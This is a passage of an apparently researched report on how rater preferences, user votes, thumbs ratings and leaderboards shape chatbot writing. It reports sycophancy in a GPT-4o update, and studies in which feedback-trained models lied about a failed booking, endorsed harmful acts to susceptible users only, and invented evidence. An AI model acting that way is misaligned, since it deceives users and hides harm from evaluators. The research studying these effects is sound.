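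After training, the models no longer applied the word "creative" correctly. The researchers paired each story with the same words in random order and asked which text was more creative. Both base models usually chose the intact story, but every trained version failed the test, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. All of them passed when asked which text was better. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may apply the word correctly, but a developer who wants less formulaic writing cannot assume that asking a judge to reward creativity will produce it.

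### Correcting for length and other known biases

Length bias is easy to correct because a program can count words. Public leaderboards adjust for style when they rank models, and developers can make similar corrections during training. Ferrara and colleagues compared two methods designed to correct length bias, R-DPO and SamPO, with their own method, bias-adjusted DPO. Their method adds to the loss a number representing how much raters favour a named feature. When an answer with that feature wins, the method treats part of the win as a result of the raters' bias, so the model learns less from it.

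The table gives results from the MultiPref data. The last column, for the small model, compares how well the model's implied rewards predict raters' choices when two answers differ in length and when they don't. A positive figure means the model has learned to favour longer answers, and a negative figure means it now favours shorter ones.

| Training method | Average tokens, small model | Average tokens, larger model | Remaining taste for length |
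|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 289 | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 378 | 0.13 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 0.09 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 | −0.04 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 341 | 344 | 0.02 |

R-DPO shortened answers most but overcorrected. At the strength its inventors recommend, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with markup rose to 70%, so the training pressure seems to have shifted from length to markup. SamPO made answers longer than ordinary DPO did. Bias-adjusted DPO removed about half of the added length and nearly all of the small model's preference for longer answers. With the signed answers, where the researchers had planted a known amount of bias, it removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

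They could not tell whether the shorter answers in the length experiment were worse, because their judge was a reward model that ranked the larger model's answers almost exactly by length. In the experiment with signed answers, they could remove the signatures before judging, and they found that bias-adjusted DPO did not lower the quality of the answers.

The main limitation of bias-adjusted DPO is that someone has to name the feature in advance and write a program to detect it. The votes alone cannot show how much of a shared preference is bias, because raters who all like long answers produce the same data whether their reasons are good or bad. A developer could name "not X but Y" as a feature, but would first have to decide how often good writing uses it. Ferrara and colleagues tested only names, length and markup.

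### Restoring variety

Zhang and colleagues' remedy for typicality bias, which they call verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then picks one. The researchers argue that the model's answers to such a request are closer to the range that the base model learned, whereas a request for one joke gets the most typical joke. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with direct requests.

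The basic version slightly lowered quality, as judged by a language model. Average scores fell from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems, from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. The drop could be larger for individual models. GPT-4.1-mini's story score, for example, fell from 50 to 43. More elaborate versions, which also ask the model to reason first or to answer over several turns, did better on poems.

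The probabilities in verbalized sampling may contribute little. In one evaluation, people rated sets of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Direct requests averaged 1.83, a plain request for several jokes 2.93, and verbalized sampling 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performed about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried a related instruction with Zephyr, asking for a story that it would give a probability below 10%. The stories were no less predictable than usual. The researchers suspect that the model wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be exactly what a base model predicts.

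Other corrections change the training itself. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including DivPO, which keeps good but unusual answers when selecting training data; Spectrum Tuning, which trains on a range of valid answers; and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

Springer and colleagues intervene earlier, during the training of the base model, by inserting short labels into the training text that describe the topic, place, people and action of each passage. During post-training, the model learns to write answers that fit such labels but does not learn which labels to choose, so its choices stay as varied as those in the original text. When it receives a prompt, it generates labels and then writes an answer to match them. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary post-training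 and the base model, while average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

The method requires a new base model, since most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers started from an ordinary one. Another language model has to label the training text, and the finished model has to generate labels before each answer. The largest model they trained this way was also tiny compared with current chatbots. And the labels describe what a text is about rather than how it is written, so a model could vary the settings of its stories and still end each one with a list of three.

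## How platform votes and user feedback enter training

Hired raters alone could have produced the habits described so far. For platforms to shape chatbots directly as well, ordinary users' votes or clicks must enter training. Developers have documented training models on forum votes, feedback in ChatGPT and votes on a public site that compares models, though mostly for models they have since replaced.

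### Reddit karma as a filter

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the web pages for training GPT-2, an early base model. Raw copies of the web contained a lot of unintelligible text, and paying people to sort it would have cost too much. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI instead collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for approval by other users. This produced 45 million links, and slightly over 8 million documents remained after OpenAI removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and other unwanted material.

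A Reddit post starts with a score of 1, so a page could qualify once its link had two more upvotes than downvotes. A threshold that low keeps out junk but doesn't select the best writing. People can also vote on a link after reading only its title, and Radford and colleagues treat karma only as a sign that users found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The filter didn't compare pieces of writing on the same subject, so it is unlikely to have made models favor any particular construction.

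### Upvotes as labels

In 2021 Anthropic used votes to train a preference model, also called a reward model, to judge which of two texts was better (Askell, Bai and colleagues, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). Careful human comparisons were scarce, so the researchers first trained the model on 8.3 million pairs of texts from public websites, then on a few thousand comparisons for each task.

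The table compares their labels with GPT-2's filter and with a later collection, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

| Data | What counted as better | Size | What else could affect the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's web pages | A link with at least 3 karma | 45 million links | The link's title, and when the user posted it |
| Anthropic, Stack Exchange | More upvotes, with a bonus if the questioner accepted the answer | 5.8 million pairs | Answering early |
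| Anthropic, Reddit | More upvotes | 1.1 million pairs | Commenting early, and the votes already showing |
| Anthropic, Wikipedia | The page after an editor undid suspected vandalism | 1.4 million pairs | The editor's judgement |
| SHP, Reddit | The later of two comments, if it had the higher score | 385,563 pairs | The votes already showing |

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about 70% of Anthropic's pairs. An answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 7 upvotes scored 3 and one with 15 scored 4, so acceptance was worth about as much as doubling the votes. The researchers did not pair answers with equal scores, such as answers with 8 and 10 upvotes, which both scored 3.

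From Reddit, they used only subreddits (topic forums) that they considered good. These included AskHistorians, but also GetMotivated, where the flat-tyre post might have done well.

With 500 comparisons for a new task, this early training noticeably raised accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 comparisons. The forums' rankings did not transfer well to new tasks. The researchers got better results by labelling each text simply "good" or "bad", and they suspect that a model trained on the rankings has to unlearn some of them before it can learn the new task.

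Training on the forum comparisons alone was usually worse than skipping this stage. The comparisons helped only when the researchers also trained the model to imitate the winning texts. Without that, they say, the model learns trivial features, such as length and how often certain words appear. If so, forum votes have the same weakness as raters' choices. But the tests covered summaries, everyday reasoning and ethics questions, so they don't show how a chatbot trained with this preference model would write.

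SHP corrects for one fault in such data, which is that early comments get more votes partly because more people see them. According to the description Stanford published with the dataset, SHP includes a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score. For example, if a comment posted at noon has 60 points and one posted at three o'clock has 40, SHP leaves the pair out, because the earlier comment's lead may come only from its three extra hours on the page.

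Reddit shows each comment's score, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high one, so 60 votes are not 60 independent judgements. Most comments cite no evidence, and the dataset's creators warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. They also advise against using a model trained on cooking votes to predict votes about cars. This counts against the idea that all voters share one quick taste, although the model may fail only because it wasn't trained on comments about cars.

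Researchers still use SHP. *VPO* (2024) uses the vote counts in preference training, so that a lopsided result gives a different training target from a close one. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses votes from four subreddits, including those for baking and philosophy, and measures success with a preference model trained partly on SHP. A language model can therefore score well by matching preferences that the scoring model learned from the same voters. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) also uses the dataset. These are research experiments, so they are good evidence that the practice continues but provide almost no evidence about the leading commercial chatbots.

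### Thumbs in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of user feedback changing a commercial chatbot is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company post-trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Much as in a feed, the outcome depends on how heavily the company weights each signal.

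The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

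Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's own evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The model had just been trained to get more thumbs-up clicks, so one of the test's measures was the same kind of signal used in training. Users may click thumbs-up because an answer helped them or because it flattered them, and counting clicks cannot separate the two.

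Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. They worried more about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy, which the company had not asked them to look for and had no release test to detect. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed these doubts and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

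In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. It also said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are among the signals it uses to teach its models how to behave, so the April update may not have been the first to learn from them. In the later account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model in an A/B test.

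This is strong evidence that thumbs ratings from ordinary users entered the training of a major chatbot, but the evidence about how they changed the model is weaker. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account includes a model trained with everything except those ratings. The testers' remarks suggest that the update changed the model's style as well as how readily it agreed, but OpenAI did not describe the new style in enough detail to connect it with hooks or the "not X but Y" construction.

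### Return visits

A company can also use feedback to choose between finished models. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI did this with the same update. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, over the objections of staff who didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

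Engineers tested the best few of many candidate versions of the ChatGPT update on users. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, which also made them more likely to return daily. OpenAI released HH despite objections from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which said that it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

HH's eagerness to continue the conversation is relevant to the last line of the flat-tyre post. ChatGPT users, unlike raters comparing two answers, can reply, and a company that counts return visits has a reason to favour a model that gets them to reply. This incentive fits HH's behaviour, but the report doesn't establish which part of the training caused it.

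Choosing between finished versions gives the company limited control, because it can only pick a manner that one of the candidates already has. Small choices in the same direction could still add up over time, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The report does not show that return visits were also a reward signal during training.

OpenAI's internal review concluded that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. If OpenAI first used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training HH, those ratings can't explain the flattery in GG.

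GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the attention to return visits by saying that people come back to things they find useful. They often do, but they also come back to things they would rather resist, such as a bowl of potato chips.

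### How Arena computes its scores

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Commenting on a critical study of the site, the developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores (Willison, 2025). Developers therefore have strong reasons to care what its voters like.

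Arena uses the same Bradley-Terry model as reward modelling, but scores each language model instead of each answer. It finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once, so a win against a strong model raises a score more than a win against a weak one. Arena then puts the scores on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on the votes the site has released.

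Voters like long, heavily formatted answers, which makes it hard to tell whether a high score reflects better content. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

**log-odds that the left model wins = score of left − score of right + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)**

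The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length difference is relative:

**length difference = (left length − right length) ÷ (left length + right length)**

A 20-token gap therefore counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02).

Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes answers twice as long as the other's. The difference in length, divided by the combined length, is 0.33. If the length coefficient were 0.6, a figure invented for this example, length would add 0.2 to the log-odds and the wordier model would win 55% of the votes. Without style control, it would score about 35 points higher. Style control attributes that lead to length and gives the models equal scores.

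Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to the number of emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

Li and colleagues point out that the analysis is observational. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case style control removes credit that the model deserves. Style control also misses any habit that nobody measures, so a model that gained votes through neat contrasts or lists of three would keep those votes unless the devices correlated with length or formatting. Because style control changes only the ranking, a model trained on the votes themselves still learns the voters' preference for length unless the developer corrects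 for it separately.

### Llama 4 and private testing

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much post-training can affect a model's standing with these voters. Meta's announcement gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to suit human preferences. In the conversations Arena published from the contest, the answers were long and chatty, with plenty of emojis.

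The gap is large, and the two models came from the same family, so tuning for conversation probably explains most of it. Meta did not publish how it tuned the model, so it is unclear whether the company trained on Arena votes, on its own raters' choices or on something else that happened to please the same people.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the study that Willison was discussing, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good. If each score has a random error of about 10 points, the top score among 27 equally good models will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in style, so a developer who keeps the winner selects for what voters like, even if no votes enter the training data.

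The study also found that some developers received far more Arena data than others, and that training on such data improved results on Arena-like tests. LMArena defended the practice in a post, calling it "a positive thing" for models to optimise for millions of people's preferences. It added that developers who test there learn which phrasing sounds more helpful and what tone feels more human.

Whether that is positive depends on how well the votes represent what people want from a model over time. Lambert writes in his Interconnects essay that many people on the team behind Olmo, an open model, think the versions with lower scores on tests such as LMArena suit their needs better. One of Goedecke's guesses about the origin of OpenAI's house style is that the company deliberately tried to win Chatbot Arena. The Llama 4 episode makes such attempts more plausible in the industry generally,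 but it is not evidence about OpenAI.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena has changed its method repeatedly since then. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. It also began marking the score of any model that a developer had tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. Fresh votes should remove most of the lead that comes from luck, but they don't remove a lead that comes from a style voters enjoy.

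Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two, and since May these votes have counted. Voters in these contests showed two further biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The second bias may arise because people prefer a manner they have got used to, or simply because the answer fits better with the earlier conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases in the same way as for style.

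Arena still used the style-controlled ranking for text in 2026. A user, andreferretti, reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing from the published data, and Arena staff updated the data by hand. But in August 2025 Arena had switched its search leaderboard back to uncorrected scores while it studied how style affects votes on search answers.

The site now also measures things that votes can miss. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena added a ranking for factual accuracy on 14 July and an index of misbehaviour by AI agents on 8 October. On 30 July it introduced AutoEval, which can score a new model without waiting for people to vote. AutoEval has the new model answer real prompts that other models have already answered, and uses a reward model trained on past votes to predict how people would vote. It combines these predictions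 with human votes on the other models. The reward model can only reproduce the preferences in the votes it was trained on, so if visitors tire of a construction, AutoEval will go on rewarding it until Arena retrains the reward model on newer votes.

### What reaches developers now

Arena is open about sharing votes with developers. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, said it would periodically publish 20% of its votes and that developers could ask for early access to the part involving their own models. Arena now states in *How It Works* that it shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers "to help them build better models". On another page, it explains that it also shares conversations with developers in private evaluations, after removing identifying details. This is good evidence that developers receive votes, but Arena does not list which developers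 train on them or how much they use.

In its 2025 accounts of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI confirmed that user feedback was among its training signals and said it would revise how it used that feedback, but didn't promise to stop using it. It didn't give the weight of the thumbs signal before or after the rollback, or explain how it measures the long-term satisfaction it promised to weight more heavily. If the measure is whether people come back, it could favour some of the same behaviour that HH's testers objected to.

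## What happens when a model is trained to win an audience

Outsiders cannot tell how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changed GPT-4o's writing. In several experiments, researchers chose how much weight to give such ratings, or made an audience's response the main goal of training, and compared the results.

### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot, can add a heart to an answer they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million examples from the chatbot to train a reward model that predicts whether an answer will get a heart. They then tuned three versions of a Llama 3 model, each with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and varied only the weight on hearts. Real users each chatted with one of the three versions, assigned at random.

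| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Change in length of answers | – | +1% | −2% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase raised the share of answers that got one from 0.10% to about 0.13%. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The writing changed more visibly, with answers becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks.

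The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, an answer containing "bye" was therefore twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many answers with a question.

The three versions differ only in one weight, so comparing them gives much stronger evidence of cause than comparing a base model with a finished assistant. The comparison also shows that different kinds of approval can favour different styles. Ending with a question, as the flat-tyre post does, makes sense where replies count, but training on hearts made such questions rarer.

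*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, trained a reward model to favour replies that keep users chatting. A reply was labelled as engaging if the user wrote back. The paper also tests labels based on star ratings and on whether users asked for a different reply. The reward model then chose the reply it scored highest from several written by the chatbot, which was not itself retrained.

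In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, choosing replies this way made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. These measures cannot show whether users were glad they spent the extra time, or which features of the chosen replies kept them talking.

### Clicks on Facebook adverts

Advertisers on Facebook often test several texts with the same picture and the same target audience, which makes it easier to attribute differences in clicks to the words. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) turned Meta's records of such tests into about 7 million pairs of human-written texts. In each pair, they labeled the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as preferred.

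A reward model trained on these pairs picked the better text in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers used it to tune a small Llama 2 model that already wrote adverts. They added a penalty for length because the model tended to write too much. With too much training, the adverts became irrelevant or repetitive even as their scores rose, so the researchers chose an earlier version, which they called AdLlama.

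For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to receive suggestions from either AdLlama or the model it was built from. They could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a plausible range for the increase of under 1% to about 13%. A reward model only slightly better than guessing was therefore enough to change how often real people clicked.

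Some of the gain may come from advertisers producing more versions of their adverts rather than from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions, and Meta's delivery system favours whichever versions perform best, so it would have had more to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues did not report how AdLlama's wording differed from the earlier model's. It may have used more hooks or named the product sooner. The earlier model had already learned from examples written to instructions such as "pose as a question" and "make actionable", so a question in an AdLlama advert would not necessarily result from training on clicks. The researchers used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to measure as reliably. They left creativity and the variety of adverts across the platform to future work.

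### Simulated shoppers, voters and social media users

El and Zou did examine the text in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), but their audience was simulated. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers, using short biographies of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader saw two messages, commented on them and chose one.

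El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most readers chose and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the readers' comments, in which readers can say what they liked or disliked about each message.

The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, where 50% is a tie. It also shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged. GPT-4o flagged sales messages for misrepresentation and messages in the other two tasks for including numbers that were not in the source, which El and Zou call disinformation.

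| Task and model | Flagged before training | Wins, rejection fine-tuning | Flagged after | Wins, text feedback | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 50.1% | 1.4% | 50.5% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 55.9% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 52.4% | 7.0% | 53.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 54.2% | 6.4% | 54.9% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 55.4% | 4.0% | 57.5% | 4.8% |
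| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 52.8% | 6.6% | 52.4% | 5.5% |

Populist language also became more common in campaign statements, rising from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. One candidate was described as a "defender of our Constitution" before training and as fighting the "radical progressive left's assault" on it afterwards. Messages encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

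The results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests, which refers to a bargain that trades honesty for success. Qwen's sales pitches hardly gained any readers, yet GPT-4o flagged more of them. Llama's social media posts gained readers while containing fewer unsupported numbers. The abstract hides some of this variation by pairing gains and harms from different experiments. For example, it sets Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share beside a 22.3% increase in disinformation from Qwen.

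Some of the large percentages are also based on few messages. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or articles, so the 57% increase in misrepresentation for Qwen after rejection fine-tuning means about 15 flagged pitches instead of 9. Chance could easily produce that difference. The largest increase, in Qwen's social media posts after text feedback, was from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance.

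The disinformation check is also narrow because it covers only numbers. It would catch a post that changed a bombing's reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80, as one trained model did, but miss a false claim without a number. In a sales example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they could not check this.

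El and Zou did not include a model trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would have shown whether fine-tuning alone makes a model less accurate, whatever the audience prefers.

### How much the audience matters

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, but several of the harms shrank or disappeared. The table shows the relative changes, averaged over both models and both training methods.

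| Behaviour | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Unsupported numbers in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsupported numbers on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | +22.1% | −5.7% |

The most consistent result was an increase in populist language, which occurred in both models, under both training methods and with both audiences. The social media average for demographic profiles is misleading, because unsupported numbers rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases. A company that trained a model on simulated readers could therefore get a more truthful model or a less truthful one, depending on how it described those readers.

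El and Zou also tested one of their trained models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one by Llama after training with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. As in Juzek and Ward's experiment, the significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks.

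This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can predict which pitches people will find appealing. But it covers only one model and one task, and real shoppers can return a product that doesn't match its pitch. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims because they know things a simulated reader doesn't. They add that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style, as language models used as judges sometimes do.

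### Manipulation and invented evidence

Because users talk to a chatbot, it can learn more about them than about an anonymous paid rater. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when such a chatbot is rewarded for thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, some of whom would approve of harmful answers.

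In one test, the chatbot tried to book a flight but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and after training the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist to endorse something harmful, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward such an endorsement, the trained model endorsed the harmful behavior to those users and advised everyone else properly. It could recognize those users by details in their background, such as signs that they were easily convinced.

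Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change because they did not include the cues that triggered the harmful answers. When the researchers used another model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about the error but began discouraging people from travelling. The researchers designed the situations to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what this kind of training can do but not how often it happens.

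Real users also give higher ratings to some agreeable behaviour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an ordinary assistant 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and one designed to be objective 3.76. The ordinary assistant was already quite flattering, and versions designed to flatter more did not score higher on average. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage objectivity, but it wouldn't necessarily reward more flattery.

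A 2026 experiment comes close to El and Zou's question, with a better check on the facts. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether a claim had any basis. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported the probability that it would convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was:

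**reward = juror's final probability of convicting − initial probability**

When the juror began at 10%, training raised the smaller prosecutor's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also invented more claims in two tasks they had not been trained on, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

Logical arguments, like misrepresentation and invented evidence, were associated with larger shifts in the juror's view, and the reward did not depend on whether a method was honest. As far as the researchers could tell, some of the invention was not deliberate. When they asked the models whether an invented claim was true, models with more training were worse at recognising it as false. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. As in El and Zou's main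 experiment, the juror and the judge of honesty were both language models, and here they were the same model.

### Learning from real posts

Few studies have used real engagement to train a model to write social media posts. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) came close in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*. They trained one version of a Llama model on the most-liked 10% of YouTube comments and another on comments chosen at random, a kind of control that El and Zou's experiment lacked.

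The researchers estimated how many likes each generated comment would get, without posting it, by averaging the likes on the real comments most similar to it in meaning. This estimate cannot account for when a comment appears or who sees it, and it would miss differences in style between comments that make the same point.

*The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) uses engagement on X, Bluesky and Mastodon to predict how well rewritten political posts would do. Rewrites selected for attention had higher predicted engagement but were less faithful to the originals. On X, predicted engagement rose with toxicity up to a moderate level, then fell. The most successful 1% of posts had a median toxicity score of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.065 for all posts. Training a model to succeed on X would therefore offer little reward for abuse, though it might reward some inaccuracy.

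A model can also be trained for more than attention. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) describes using DPO to make news text more engaging without making it too polarising.

### From audience-trained models to general assistants

These experiments can show the effects of training on a particular signal, which ordinary RLHF data cannot, because the researchers chose the signal and then measured what changed. Studies of raters' choices can find a preference for headings or cheerful language, but researchers then have to infer how training on that preference would change a model. Han and colleagues observed the effect of training directly, in a general assistant with real users.

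That is still a test by one company, and it does not show how much weight, if any, Meta gave hearts when training the models it later released. The other models were built for narrower tasks, such as writing adverts or playing fictional characters, or learned from simulated audiences. The evidence that a leading general assistant learned from user feedback comes from OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, which lacks the comparison needed to isolate the effect of that feedback.

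There is also some evidence that general assistants in 2023 were not already optimised for engagement. Engineers working with the neighbourhood network Nextdoor wanted a language model to write subject lines that would get people to open emails. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) reports that such models were not naturally good at this, because they had mostly been trained with human feedback to follow instructions. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) explains that the engineers had the model generate several subject lines, then used a reward model trained on users' preferences to pick one. Newer assistants may be different.

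None of these studies reports how often the trained models used "not X but Y" or lists of three. A developer could find out by repeating Han and colleagues' comparison with each of its own feedback signals and counting the constructions that readers complain about.

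## The house style and its competing explanations

Researchers have counted several of the features that readers complain about in models' writing, though usually without knowing how developers trained the models. The counts cover favoured words, contrasts such as "not X but Y", em dashes, lists and bold type. There is less evidence on groups of three and uplifting endings.

### Contrasts

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted uses of "rather than" in research papers on language technology. The phrase appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in 1,821 papers from 2026, more than seven times as often. "Instead of" became rarer over the same period, so writers were not using more contrasts of every kind.

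Many of the 2026 authors probably had help from a chatbot. To see what models do alone, the researchers gave them the titles and abstracts of papers from 2019 and asked for complete papers.

| Writer | "Rather than" per 1,000 words | "X, not Y" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors, 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
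| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The GPT models worked from 200 papers. The Claude and Tülu figures come from 45 of these, in which the human rate of "rather than" was 0.07. Neither GPT-4o, from 2024, nor Tülu 3, an open model from the same period, used the phrase more often than the human authors. Both models wrote much shorter papers than the researchers requested, but the figures suggest that the habit of overusing "rather than" is newer than chatbots themselves.

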